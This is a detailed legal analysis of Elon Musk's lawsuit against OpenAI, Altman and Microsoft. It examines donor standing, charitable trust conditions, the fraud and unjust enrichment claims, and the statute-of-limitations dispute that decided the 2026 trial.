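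Philip Pinkert opened a donor-advised fund at Schwab Charitable in 2007. He later sued, claiming that the charity paid excessive fees to the investment company Charles Schwab, which left him less to give away. The Ninth Circuit held that he had no standing. He had given up control of the money and kept only the right to offer nonbinding advice, and he did not claim that Schwab Charitable had refused to listen to it.

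Gonzalez Rogers cited the Ninth Circuit for a broader proposition, that a donor lacks standing because he gave up title and control in exchange for a tax deduction. Those words come from the trial court's June 2021 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. The difference helps Musk a little, because the appeals court considered not only the loss of control but also whether anyone had interfered with Pinkert's right to advise. That leaves some room for a donor who can show interference.

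She distinguished *Pinkert* partly on the ground that Musk was suing the charity that received his money, for breaking the terms of his gift, whereas Pinkert was suing his own fund over its fees. The cases do differ here, since Pinkert had agreed to pay fees when he opened his account and did not allege that Schwab Charitable had broken a promise about them. But OpenAI thought the difference weakened Musk's case, because he was one step further removed from the money. If a donor has no legal interest in the money while it is in his own account, it is not obvious how he acquires one when the fund gives it away. OpenAI said that no court had ever allowed a donor to a donor-advised fund or fiscal sponsor to sue the receiving charity for breach of charitable trust.

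Gonzalez Rogers also relied on Musk's right to advise the funds through which he had sent money to OpenAI. This seems the weakest part of her reasoning. Vanguard and Fidelity followed his advice, just as Schwab Charitable had followed Pinkert's in the past, and that counted against Pinkert. Musk could answer that a right to recommend a charity is worth little if the charity lies to him about its plans. That would be an injury, but it belongs more naturally to his fraud claim.

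Other parts of *Pinkert* leave room for such a claim. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Judge Daniel Bress noted that Pinkert did not accuse Schwab Charitable of misleading him into opening the account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also contrasted Pinkert's case with a 2018 case in which donors sued Fidelity's charitable fund for breaking specific promises about how it would sell stock they had given.

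The judge's remaining argument was that the trial court in *Pinkert* had distinguished "this precise scenario" by treating *L.B. Research* as a case about a restricted gift. She noted that the Ninth Circuit affirmed the trial court's decision. But the Ninth Circuit affirmed on Article III alone and declined to consider California law, and the trial court had discussed *L.B. Research* in the California law part of its ruling. In that same part, the trial court held that Pinkert, as a donor to a donor-advised fund, had neither statutory standing nor a special interest. OpenAI argued much the same about Musk. The judge's comparison also assumes that Musk's gifts were restricted, which OpenAI denied.

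Her practical concern is more persuasive than these distinctions. She wrote that accepting OpenAI's argument would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". If two people each gave $1 million to a charity on the same promise, one directly and the other through Fidelity, then on OpenAI's view of Article III the donor who used Fidelity could never enforce the promise in federal court, even in a state whose law allowed donors to sue. OpenAI replied that such donors give up control in exchange for a tax deduction. But the Ninth Circuit described giving up control as a general principle of charitable deductions, so that exchange alone does not explain why the two donors should be treated differently.

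### The statutory route

Musk had another possible basis for suing under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust by a nonprofit corporation: the corporation, a member acting in its name, an officer or director, the attorney general, anyone the attorney general authorizes to sue on the state's behalf, and a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets.

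OpenAI argued that section 5142 does not apply to it, because the Code defines "corporation" to cover nonprofits formed under California law, and OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit. A separate chapter of the Code covers companies formed elsewhere, and it does not incorporate section 5142. OpenAI also relied on the internal affairs doctrine, under which only one state, normally the one that chartered the company, should regulate how a company governs itself.

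Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in a footnote. She wrote that the doctrine gives way when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the dispute, and that OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California. She fairly answers the argument based on the doctrine, but not the one about the definition, because even if California law governs, a court still has to decide whether this California statute covers a Delaware corporation.

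She then found that Musk qualified through his "special interest and arguable quasi-contractual interest". A special interest is not on the statute's list, and treating a quasi-contract as a "contractual" interest stretches the word, because a quasi-contract is not a real contract. This finding had little effect on the January ruling, because she had already found that Musk could sue under the common law.

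Musk also invoked section 17510.8 of the Business and Professions Code, which deals with charities that solicit donations. OpenAI replied that only the attorney general can enforce duties under that section, and that it does not cover requests within a charity's own membership, as Musk was a member of OpenAI until February 2018. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on this in January, and the dispute lasted into the trial. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reported on 30 April that the two sides were still arguing over whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" Musk's gifts.

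### The attorney general's refusal

Musk could have avoided much of this argument by becoming a relator, a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue on the state's behalf. He and Shivon Zilis applied, but the attorney general turned them down on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the office also declined to join the lawsuit, saying it did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest.

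Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, questioned Musk's motives in a letter quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). "It appears, however, that Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use," Noble wrote, adding that a relator generally has no personal stake in the case. The suspicion was understandable, since Musk had bid for OpenAI's assets only two months earlier.

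Musk's lawyers replied that he had no interest in acquiring OpenAI unless it dismantled its nonprofit structure, PYMNTS reported. They also told the court that the office appeared to "misapprehend" the complaint, according to Law360's *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*. Noble refused to reconsider, writing in a further letter that the law provided no basis for doing so and that the office was answering only "as a courtesy", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (June 2025).

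The refusal is weak evidence of whether OpenAI broke a trust. In *Holt*, too, the attorney general would not lend the state's authority, and the court let the trustees go ahead without it. Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's standing sufficient in March 2025, before the refusal. On 1 May she let the trust claim proceed, in a single sentence that referred back to that finding. She later excluded the 2025 decisions of the attorneys general from evidence at trial.

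Musk's case went further than *Holt* in one respect, because his trust claim went to trial with nobody there to represent the public. In *Holt*, Traynor had reassured the attorney general that trustees' lawsuits would not usurp the office's role, since the attorney general would be a necessary party and would speak for the public. But Musk had made the attorney general a party to only one claim, and that claim ended in March 2025.

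### Whether Musk's gifts had conditions

Even if Musk had standing, his claim would fail unless his gifts had created a trust that he could enforce, and the Third Restatement helps him less on this point. Under a comment to section 28, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust within the meaning of the Restatement, but a gift for a specific purpose does. The comment's example is a gift to an institution to support medical research.

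OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were for its general purposes. It said Musk had access to the tax filings and accounts, which showed no restricted donations, and never objected. The restrictions his lawyers listed were the same as the public commitments in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and charter, which apply to everyone's donations. OpenAI quoted the charity law scholar Evelyn Brody, who wrote in 2007 that the Restatement's commentary covers restricted gifts to charitable corporations but not gifts for their general purposes.

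OpenAI argued that this showed no trust existed, but the cases it cited support a narrower conclusion. One of them, *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, a 1953 California Supreme Court decision, treats all the assets of a purely charitable corporation as subject to a charitable trust for the purposes in its articles. In *Holt*, the court likewise looked for the college's purpose in its articles of incorporation and did not ask what any donor had specified. Under this approach, OpenAI would have had to use Musk's money for its stated purposes even if he had attached no conditions, and the attorney general could have enforced that obligation. Musk needed conditions of his own because he wanted to enforce the trust himself.

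Musk testified that his gifts had two conditions, open source and nonprofit status. OpenAI called his deposition testimony "dispositive" against him, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited it in his favour, and his credibility was a question for trial.

The evidence for conditions is stronger for some gifts than for others. In an email of 20 September 2017, Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". That reads very much like a condition, though it mentions only the nonprofit structure, not open source. But OpenAI says Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts the month before. If so, the email could apply only to the office rent he paid afterwards. For the earlier and larger payments, he had to rely on the founding discussions. In his complaint, he alleges that in June 2015 he agreed to commit funding provided that OpenAI would be a nonprofit.

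OpenAI also argued that conditions which merely repeat the charter are not specific enough to create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument as a matter of law. She wrote in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that no case required a donor to add something to the charity's existing mission. She cited the Restatement's example of a gift to support medical research, which creates a trust even though medical research is "intertwined in the fabric of a research hospital or ...".

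The analogy does not prove the point by itself. A research hospital also treats patients, trains doctors and puts up buildings, so a gift for medical research funds only one of its activities. The hospital could break that condition by spending the money on a new ward, even though the ward serves its general mission. Musk's alleged conditions describe what kind of organisation OpenAI as a whole should be, rather than which part of its work to fund, and that looks more like a general purpose than a specific one.

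A better argument for the same result is that a condition can match the charter on the day of the gift and still add something, because a charity can amend its charter, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it dropped the reference to open source. A donor who wanted the original commitment to last would have had good reason to insist on it separately. If Musk demanded open source without the charter's qualification "when applicable", his condition was also stricter than the charter from the start. Gonzalez Rogers hinted at this argument when she described his alleged condition as one that OpenAI "remain that way", but did not develop it.

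She also did not answer one of OpenAI's objections. The grants came from Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org. OpenAI argued that Musk had no power to attach binding conditions to them, and that there was no evidence the three organisations had attached any. Musk's best reply is probably that he told OpenAI his terms directly and it accepted the money knowing them. That might be enough to create a trust, but a court would still have to treat him as the settlor of money he no longer owned.

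In March 2025, when the claim was at the injunction stage, *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) reported differing views from two law professors. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School said that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control whether a nonprofit converts, any more than a parent can control whether a grown child chooses social justice or investment banking. Michael Dorff of UCLA called the injunction ruling "a big win" for Musk and said that a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct, which OpenAI's was not.

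These views can be reconciled because Kohli Tewari was talking about what a donor can control, while Dorff's point about defunct purposes concerned a challenge that the attorneys general might bring. It is quite possible that OpenAI departed from its charitable purpose and that Musk was the wrong person to sue over it.

The trial did not settle whether Musk's gifts had conditions, because the jury found that he had sued too late. In closing arguments, Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told the jury that no testimony or evidence showed any restrictions on the gifts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury's finding on timing also avoided what Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) called "a potentially landmark ruling" on whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission.

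## The fraud and unjust enrichment claims against OpenAI

The fraud claim gave Musk a way around some of the problems with his trust claim. If Altman and Brockman lied to get his money, he could sue over the lie even if his gifts had no conditions and only the attorney general could enforce a trust. But he would have to prove what the two men were thinking when they reassured him in 2017. He brought the claim against both of them and the nonprofit. OpenAI (2026) noted in a filing shortly before the trial that no other OpenAI company was a defendant to the claim.

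### When a promise can be a fraud

Fraud in California has five elements: a misrepresentation (a false statement or the concealment of a fact), knowledge that it is false, intent to make another person rely on it, justifiable reliance by that person, and resulting damage.

Although a misrepresentation must concern a fact and a promise concerns the future, a promise may be fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it. Lawyers call this promissory fraud. The California Supreme Court explained in *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), which Gonzalez Rogers quoted, that making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a person without that intention misstates a fact about their own mind. Someone who intends to keep a promise but later changes their mind has not committed fraud. Musk therefore could not prove his case just by showing that OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019.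 He also needed evidence of what Altman and Brockman intended when they reassured him.

### The emails and notes of 2017 and January 2018

The founders were already discussing a for-profit company when the assurances began. OpenAI (2024) maintains that Musk agreed in the summer of 2017 that a for-profit was the next step, and that in the autumn he demanded majority equity, absolute control and to be chief executive. Musk can point to an email from August. When Shivon Zilis sent him the corporate structure that Altman and Brockman were proposing, he called it "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start a company, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. That might mean he objected to any for-profit structure, or only to theirs.

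Notes of a call that September, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), favour the second reading. In the January order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk insisted OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". In the notes, Musk uses those words while asking how to "transition from non-profit" to something that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something" (by B-corp, the founders meant a public benefit corporation). He added that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". OpenAI says that he set up a public benefit corporation for this purpose the same month. A jury could still have believed that Musk wanted the charity to survive, but it would have had more trouble believing that he regarded any for-profit company as a betrayal.

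In private notes from September about the terms Musk was offering, Brockman wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and complained that accepting those terms would ruin "the economics". The notes show that Brockman had a financial motive, but not that he deceived Musk, who was also negotiating over a for-profit company that month.

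The talks broke down on 20 September. The email thread in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that Brockman and Sutskever had sent a letter asking all four founders to meet that day and tell one another the truth. Musk replied that he had had enough. They could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". In another email that day, he wrote that this was "not an ultimatum" to accept the earlier proposal, which was no longer on offer.

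This exchange helps Musk because it shows that his co-founders knew what he wanted to hear and what they might lose by not saying it. That bears on whether they intended him to rely on their answers, but it does not show that the answers were false.

Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Musk had just asked for a commitment, but Altman did not use that word. Gonzalez Rogers identified no private note in which Altman contradicted himself, and the best evidence of his thinking comes from Brockman's notes of a conversation six weeks later. In that conversation, Altman described his views as "weakly held" and told Brockman and Sutskever that if they would be unhappy with the nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp". Someone can be enthusiastic about a structure and still give it up to keep two valuable colleagues, but Musk could fairly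 say that he would have wanted to know how weakly Altman held those views.

Musk received two more assurances through Zilis, that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure and that Altman was happy to keep the nonprofit and go on supporting it. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* describes Brockman's assurance as an email to Zilis. OpenAI's motion called both assurances a "second-hand report", and Bloomberg Law likewise describes an email from Zilis to Musk. If the message was her summary, a jury could be less sure of Brockman's exact words. The order and Bloomberg Law both call Zilis an OpenAI board member, but according to OpenAI she joined the board only after Musk had left, and in 2017 was his liaison with the company. Her role as liaison probably helps Musk, since anyone who reassured her would have expected the message to reach him.

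OpenAI says Musk wanted more than these assurances. By its account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to leave for some time, and signing a non-solicitation agreement. They considered this but never agreed. The January order does not mention the proposal, and OpenAI is not a neutral source. But if its account is right, Musk knew he had not yet received the firm commitment he asked for in September.

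The most damaging evidence is what Brockman wrote on 6 November. After breakfast with Sutskever, he recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were working on a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "we want him out" and predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

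In her legal analysis, Gonzalez Rogers shortened Brockman's remark about lying, writing that he could not say he was committed because that would be "a lie". But his sentence was conditional, and the next lines, which she did not quote, suggest that he was working out something true to tell Musk. He wrote that the statement "must be" that they had concerns and wanted to see "the fundraising landscape". OpenAI says he and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's terms and then create a for-profit without his approval, so they did not accept the terms.

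That explanation fits the remark about lying quite well, but it fits less well with the prediction that Musk's complaint would be correct. OpenAI also says that the two men's preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" and that they had shared their thinking with Musk. If so, it is not obvious why Brockman expected to deserve an accusation of dishonesty. He may have been imagining what Musk could say if they later converted without him. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) observed that some readings of the notes are "perhaps innocuous", but an innocent reading was not enough for OpenAI to win at summary judgment.

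The notes also describe a meeting at which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to get more results and raise money within the nonprofit. Musk doubted that anyone would give them the sums they needed, but encouraged them to try. He complained that he had not expected to supply 70 percent of the cash. If that figure was right, OpenAI had a strong reason to keep him happy, although he had already stopped his quarterly gifts.

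Afterwards Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". This wording is very useful to Musk's lawyers, but the passage reads at least as naturally as a reason not to convert. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking "maybe we should flip to a for profit". He was plainly tempted, though "maybe" suggests that they had not decided.

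Brockman wrote all these November notes after the September assurances, which weakens them as evidence of fraud. A jury could infer that he already felt the same way in September, or that his preference grew stronger when the nonprofit began to look short of money.

The assurances continued into January 2018, after Brockman had written the November notes, which makes the gap in time less of a problem for Musk. Brockman told him that OpenAI would "try" its "best to remain a non-profit" because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". But a promise to try also implies that OpenAI might fail, and OpenAI says it spent those months raising money for the nonprofit.

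OpenAI adds that in mid-January Musk supported an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. He had withdrawn his support by the end of the month. If he did support it, he can hardly have thought Brockman was promising that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm. The January 2026 order does not discuss the coin offering, but it quotes Altman as working on a structure that did not rely on "a public offering". That structure was probably an alternative to the coin offering. By March, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman was sharing plans for a "new commercial venture" with Microsoft. The judge did not use this against Altman on the fraud claim, but it is better evidence of his intentions than anything he wrote to Musk.

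### Feelings, promises and money already given

OpenAI argued that none of this was a false statement of fact. It called the September assurances "at best, expressions of present feeling", and cited *Clay v. Koch*, a 1996 federal trial court decision that a statement of being "committed" to a company was too vague to support a fraud claim. The word "enthusiastic" seems even vaguer than "committed".

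Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in one sentence, writing that the assurances concerned "the existence and maintenance of the non-profit structure", which was potentially a matter of fact. She did not discuss *Clay*. She had already ruled in May 2025, before Musk needed any evidence, that the alleged promises were "actionable non-puffery", meaning they were specific enough to support a lawsuit.

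Her conclusion is easier to defend if one reads the emails together. Musk had demanded a firm commitment and threatened to stop paying. Altman's reply the next day can fairly be read as an answer to that demand, though its wording was softer. The distinction between feelings and facts gives OpenAI only limited help, because under *Lazar* a person's state of mind is a fact, so if Altman was not enthusiastic, he told Musk something false. OpenAI's stronger argument is that Altman may have been sincere in September 2017 and that nothing in his email ruled out a change of mind the following year.

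OpenAI also objected that Musk had given most of the money before anyone reassured him, so the reassurances could not have prompted those gifts. The judge accepted this reasoning but said it did not make the statements any less fraudulent. The timing instead affected the damages Musk could recover and the deadline for suing.

The objection could still have eliminated most of the claim's value. According to OpenAI, Musk's only regular contributions after August 2017 were rent payments. He paid just under $10 million in rent after leaving the board and $12.7 million in total, so the assurances could have induced between a quarter and a third of his $38 million. To recover the rest as damages for fraud, he would have needed to prove an earlier lie. He could point to earlier statements, such as Altman's June 2015 plan for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", to which Musk had replied "Agree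 on all". But the judge's analysis of the fraud claim cites no evidence that Altman or Brockman was insincere in 2015 or 2016.

### Whether Musk relied on the assurances

Musk had to show that he actually relied on what he was told and that doing so was reasonable. OpenAI said that his own deposition testimony disproved both points. He testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", after which he stopped his quarterly gifts. He also began to suspect that his co-founders' real goal was a closed-source company built for maximum profit. OpenAI cited a 2015 federal trial court decision, *Major v. Ocean Spray Cranberries*, for the rule that a plaintiff who testifies that she never believed a statement cannot claim to have relied on it.

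Gonzalez Rogers replied that Musk's testimony did not "conclusively establish" that he knew he could not rely on them. Musk had also testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was" and that its mission as a nonprofit, open-source company continued. Under California law, a jury decides whether reliance was reasonable, except in "the rare case" where the undisputed facts allow only one answer.

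The order of events supports her. OpenAI itself says that Musk stopped the quarterly gifts in August and that the alleged misrepresentations came in September. Someone who suspects fraud, complains and then receives a denial may well believe the denial, so Musk's earlier suspicion does not prove that he disbelieved the later statements. It does make his reliance on them look less reasonable. A donor who already thought that his partners were tricking him might have wanted more than a one-line email and a message through his own employee, and if OpenAI is right about October, Musk did want more.

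Musk's best evidence that he relied on the assurances was that he kept paying. In September he had threatened to stop funding OpenAI, yet he went on paying its rent for three more years. The judge held that these "millions of dollars" in payments created a factual dispute about his reliance. Without any payments after the assurances, it would also have been hard to say how the assurances harmed him.

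Musk's payments from before March 2019 fit his account well. His later payments are weaker evidence, however, because OpenAI had by then publicly announced its for-profit arm, and he had to believe that the nonprofit was still in charge despite it. He also never resumed his quarterly gifts of $5 million, a rate of $20 million a year. The rent he paid after leaving the board averaged a little under $4 million a year. A jury might have concluded that he was partly reassured, or that he was keeping up an old arrangement while putting his main effort elsewhere.

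No jury decided the two fraud claims, because the judge let Musk withdraw them on 24 April 2026, according to Mealey's *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk still testified six days later that OpenAI had "reassured" him.

### Constructive fraud

A defendant can be liable for constructive fraud without meaning to deceive anyone, so under this claim Musk would not have had to argue over what Altman and Brockman intended. Constructive fraud requires a fiduciary or confidential relationship, in which the law expects loyalty and candour; an act, omission or concealment that breaches that duty; reliance; and damage.

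This mattered most for the things Musk says he wasn't told. Keeping quiet is ordinarily fraud only if the person had a duty to speak, and a fiduciary often has one. If OpenAI owed Musk such a duty, he could complain that Brockman and Sutskever had not told him how much they preferred a B-corp, or that Altman sent him the 2019 announcement without explaining that the nonprofit's intellectual property would move to the new partnership. There was much less evidence about Altman's private intentions than about Brockman's, and such a duty would also have made the claim against Altman easier to prove.

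The constructive fraud claim required a fiduciary duty, which was difficult to establish because business partners and donors do not automatically have a fiduciary relationship with the people they fund. In May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers accepted that one might arise from "a contract or charitable trust". Musk had dropped his last contract claim by January, which left only the trust as a possible basis. OpenAI argued that he had no right to enforce a trust and so had no fiduciary relationship to rely on. The judge had already rejected that argument on the trust claim, and she let the constructive fraud claim go forward in a single short paragraph.

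If a jury had found that Musk's gifts created no trust, the constructive fraud claim would have failed too, but the ordinary fraud claim could have survived. Finding a trust would not have guaranteed that the constructive fraud claim succeeded, because the jury might still have decided that Musk had not relied on anything OpenAI did or failed to disclose. The January order also does not justify the judge's assumption that a charity holding money in trust owes its fiduciary duty to the donor. Having a right to enforce a trust is different from being owed the trustee's loyalty, and a charitable trust exists for the benefit of the public.

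### Unjust enrichment without a lie

Musk's remaining claim against OpenAI was unjust enrichment, which required him to show that the defendants received a benefit and unjustly kept it at his expense. He did not have to prove a lie or a duty of loyalty. Federal courts in California treat unjust enrichment as a quasi-contract claim for restitution, the return of the benefit. A benefit can qualify if the defendant got it through mistake, fraud, coercion or a request.

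OpenAI's main objection was that California makes a plaintiff choose between claiming unjust enrichment and suing in tort, that is, for a civil wrong such as fraud. In *McBride v. Boughton* (2004), the Court of Appeal described unjust enrichment as a remedy for someone who decides "not to sue in tort", and Musk was also suing for fraud. OpenAI also pointed to the wording of his unjust enrichment claim, which alleged that OpenAI had solicited his money "under the false pretense" that the money would go to charity.

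Gonzalez Rogers found that the claims were based on different facts. The fraud claim concerned what the defendants told Musk, while the unjust enrichment claim concerned whether OpenAI honoured an implied agreement about the use of his money. If Altman and Brockman sincerely wanted a nonprofit in 2017 and changed their minds in 2018, for example, Musk would lose on fraud because they had not lied. He might still win on unjust enrichment, because OpenAI had kept his money after abandoning the understanding on which he gave it.

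OpenAI's objection to the complaint had some merit, because the complaint mixes the two theories freely. The judge relied instead on the narrower version of the claim that Musk's lawyers affirmed at the hearing. In exchange, they had to concede that the claim did not rest on fraud, which left it with a shorter deadline.

The judge was less clear about what made the enrichment unjust. Musk had disclaimed fraud as the basis, and nobody suggested coercion. The most obvious remaining basis is that OpenAI asked him for money. But she rejected OpenAI's division of the claim into a request theory and a fraud theory, and did not choose another label.

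### Why Musk did not need to expect payment

OpenAI argued that a claim based on a request succeeds only if both sides expected the plaintiff to be paid. Nobody had expected OpenAI to pay Musk, and if he had expected something substantial in return, his payments would generally not have counted as charitable contributions at all. On this view a genuine donor could never bring such a claim. (OpenAI seemed to drop the argument in its reply brief, the judge noted, then raised it again at the hearing.)

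The judge answered that the rule belongs to *quantum meruit*, a form of quasi-contract that lets people recover the reasonable value of services. If a builder repairs a neighbour's roof, for example, a court needs to know whether it was a job or a favour. She held that the rule did not apply to Musk because he was suing over money. But Musk also says that he gave OpenAI his time, expertise and reputation, and a theory that "does not relate to" services offers no obvious way to recover their value.

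OpenAI had a case closer to Musk's situation than its general rule. In *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship* (2023), a man said he had donated his services to a university on condition that it keep a campus permanently. The California Court of Appeal rejected his quasi-contract claim, holding that he was trying to enforce "the terms of a conditional donation". It found no authority for using quasi-contract to recover the value of such donations to a nonprofit. The opinion carries limited weight because it is unpublished and involved services, but its remark about conditional donations fits Musk's position rather well. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention the case.

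### What Musk gave up by dropping implied contract

Musk still had an unjust enrichment claim at summary judgment only because he had chosen it over breach of an implied contract in October 2025. If he had proved an implied contract, he could have claimed the value of what OpenAI promised him. Unjust enrichment, a quasi-contract claim, entitles the plaintiff only to restitution. The difference may not have mattered much to him, since he later sought a share of OpenAI's gains on all four of his claims against it.

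The choice did more damage to his other claims. It ended the interference claim against Microsoft and removed the contract that might have supported constructive fraud if the trust failed. It also made his position awkward to describe. OpenAI, quoting an earlier order, said he had abandoned his "allegations that a contract existed between the parties". Yet the judge described his surviving theory as a claim that OpenAI broke the terms of an "implied agreement", which sounds much like the claim he had just given up.

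With the contract claim gone, Musk faced one fewer argument against his fraud claim. OpenAI had been prepared to argue that California law barred the fraud claim because it was not independent of the contract claim, but it left that argument out of its motion.

The claim Musk dropped was probably weak. Gonzalez Rogers had let it past the pleading stage in May 2025, when he needed only to allege an agreement shown by the parties' conduct, but at trial he would have had to prove one. On 30 April 2026, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, Musk acknowledged that there was no contract on the terms of his donation, Bloomberg Law reported. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. He had relied on his understanding of OpenAI's mission and a review of its charter.

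## Whether Musk sued in time

OpenAI's last argument against the fraud and unjust enrichment claims was that Musk had brought them too late. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for each kind of claim, and a plaintiff who misses it loses even if the claim is strong. Gonzalez Rogers left the question for trial, where it decided the case.

### The deadlines and when they start

California allows three years to sue for fraud and two for a claim based on an unwritten obligation. The judge applied the two-year limit to Musk's unjust enrichment claim because his lawyers had conceded that it did not depend on fraud. OpenAI argued that the three-year limit applied to constructive fraud as well. In May, the judge told the jurors to use three years for the charitable trust claim, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026).

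Musk sued the OpenAI defendants on 5 August 2024. His claims were in time only if the limitations period began on or after 5 August 2021 for the three-year claims and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. He added Microsoft on 14 November 2024, so the cut-off for the claim against it was 14 November 2021.

The limitations period ordinarily starts when the last element of the claim occurs. Under the discovery rule, it starts later if the plaintiff neither knew of the claim nor had reason to know of it. The fraud statute has its own discovery rule: a claim does not arise until the victim discovers "the facts constituting the fraud or mistake".

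However, a plaintiff cannot delay the deadline by ignoring warning signs. Facts that should make a reasonable person suspicious can start the limitations period, which lawyers call inquiry notice. If a bookkeeper steals from a shop in 2015 and the owner finds out in 2022, the owner's three years to sue would normally run from 2022. But if the bank wrote to the owner in 2018 about missing deposits, the three years might run from then, even if the owner ignored the letter.

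OpenAI and Gonzalez Rogers described inquiry notice slightly differently. OpenAI relied on *Vera v. REL-BC*, a 2021 California appeal decision, under which the limitations period starts when a plaintiff learns "facts that should raise suspicion and trigger a further investigation". It also cited *Hamilton Materials v. Dow Chemical*, a 2007 Ninth Circuit decision, to argue that notice of a "potential misrepresentation" is enough. Gonzalez Rogers quoted a different passage from *Hamilton*, under which the period depends on when the plaintiff learned, or was on notice, that a statement was false. Her version is slightly more favorable to Musk, because a person can have grounds for suspicion well before having grounds to think that somebody lied.

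### Testing the dates

The table shows when each deadline would have passed if the clock had started on each of the dates in dispute.

| Possible start | What happened | Fraud deadline | Unjust enrichment deadline | In time on 5 August 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | By now Musk suspected that his co-founders were swindling him | September 2020 | September 2019 | No |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sent Musk a term sheet for OpenAI LP | 31 August 2021 | 31 August 2020 | No |
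| 6 March 2019 | Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI LP | 6 March 2022 | 6 March 2021 | No |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment | July 2022 | July 2021 | No |
| September 2020 | Musk posted that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI | September 2023 | September 2022 | No |
| 14 September 2020 | Musk made his last payment | 14 September 2023 | 14 September 2022 | No |
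| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion | January 2026 | January 2025 | Yes |

The claims are timely only under the 2023 date. If the limitations period had started in September 2020, the fraud claim would have been almost a year late and the unjust enrichment claim almost two years late. Using the filing date of Musk's earlier state-court lawsuit, which he filed on 29 February 2024 and later dropped, would not have helped him, because the last column would be the same.

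### What Musk knew by 2019

OpenAI proposed two starting points for the fraud claim, 2017 and 2019. It argued that Musk's testimony about being "swindled" showed he had reason to investigate by September 2017, seven years before he sued. Gonzalez Rogers responded by citing her ruling on reliance, where she found that the testimony did not prove Musk knew he could not trust the assurances. That does not fully answer the argument, because inquiry notice requires only suspicion, not knowledge. Musk's better answer is that he voiced his suspicion and received assurances until January 2018, so he did at least some of the investigation the law requires.

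The case for 2019 is stronger because it rests on documents. Musk did not respond to the term sheet Altman sent him in August 2018 or to the draft announcement in March 2019. Five days after the draft, when the press reported on OpenAI LP, he asked Altman to make explicit that he had no financial interest in "the for-profit arm of OpenAI", so he knew that OpenAI had one. OpenAI argued that he had taken steps to protect his own interests "without crying 'fraud' for years".

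In its April 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI also alleged that Altman had kept Musk informed about fundraising throughout 2018, and that Musk had turned down an offer of equity in the new company. Gonzalez Rogers mentioned neither allegation in the January ruling. The equity offer would help OpenAI show that Musk knew the new company wasn't a charity, since a charity has no equity to offer.

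Musk also had people near OpenAI who could keep him informed. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in her account of the facts that those close to him "received intel on OpenAI's plans". According to the complaint, Shivon Zilis was a member of the nonprofit from 11 March 2019, the day OpenAI announced the partnership, to 23 March 2023. The judge described her as "a conduit between Musk and OpenAI" in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Zilis's seat on the board makes Musk's ignorance until 2023 harder to believe, though it does not prove that she passed on what she learned there.

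### Musk's answer

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually, so no single step before 2023 revealed what was happening. He also called OpenAI's public disclosures "bare bones" and said they hid that the profit cap was "illusory" and how much of the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property had moved to the for-profit.

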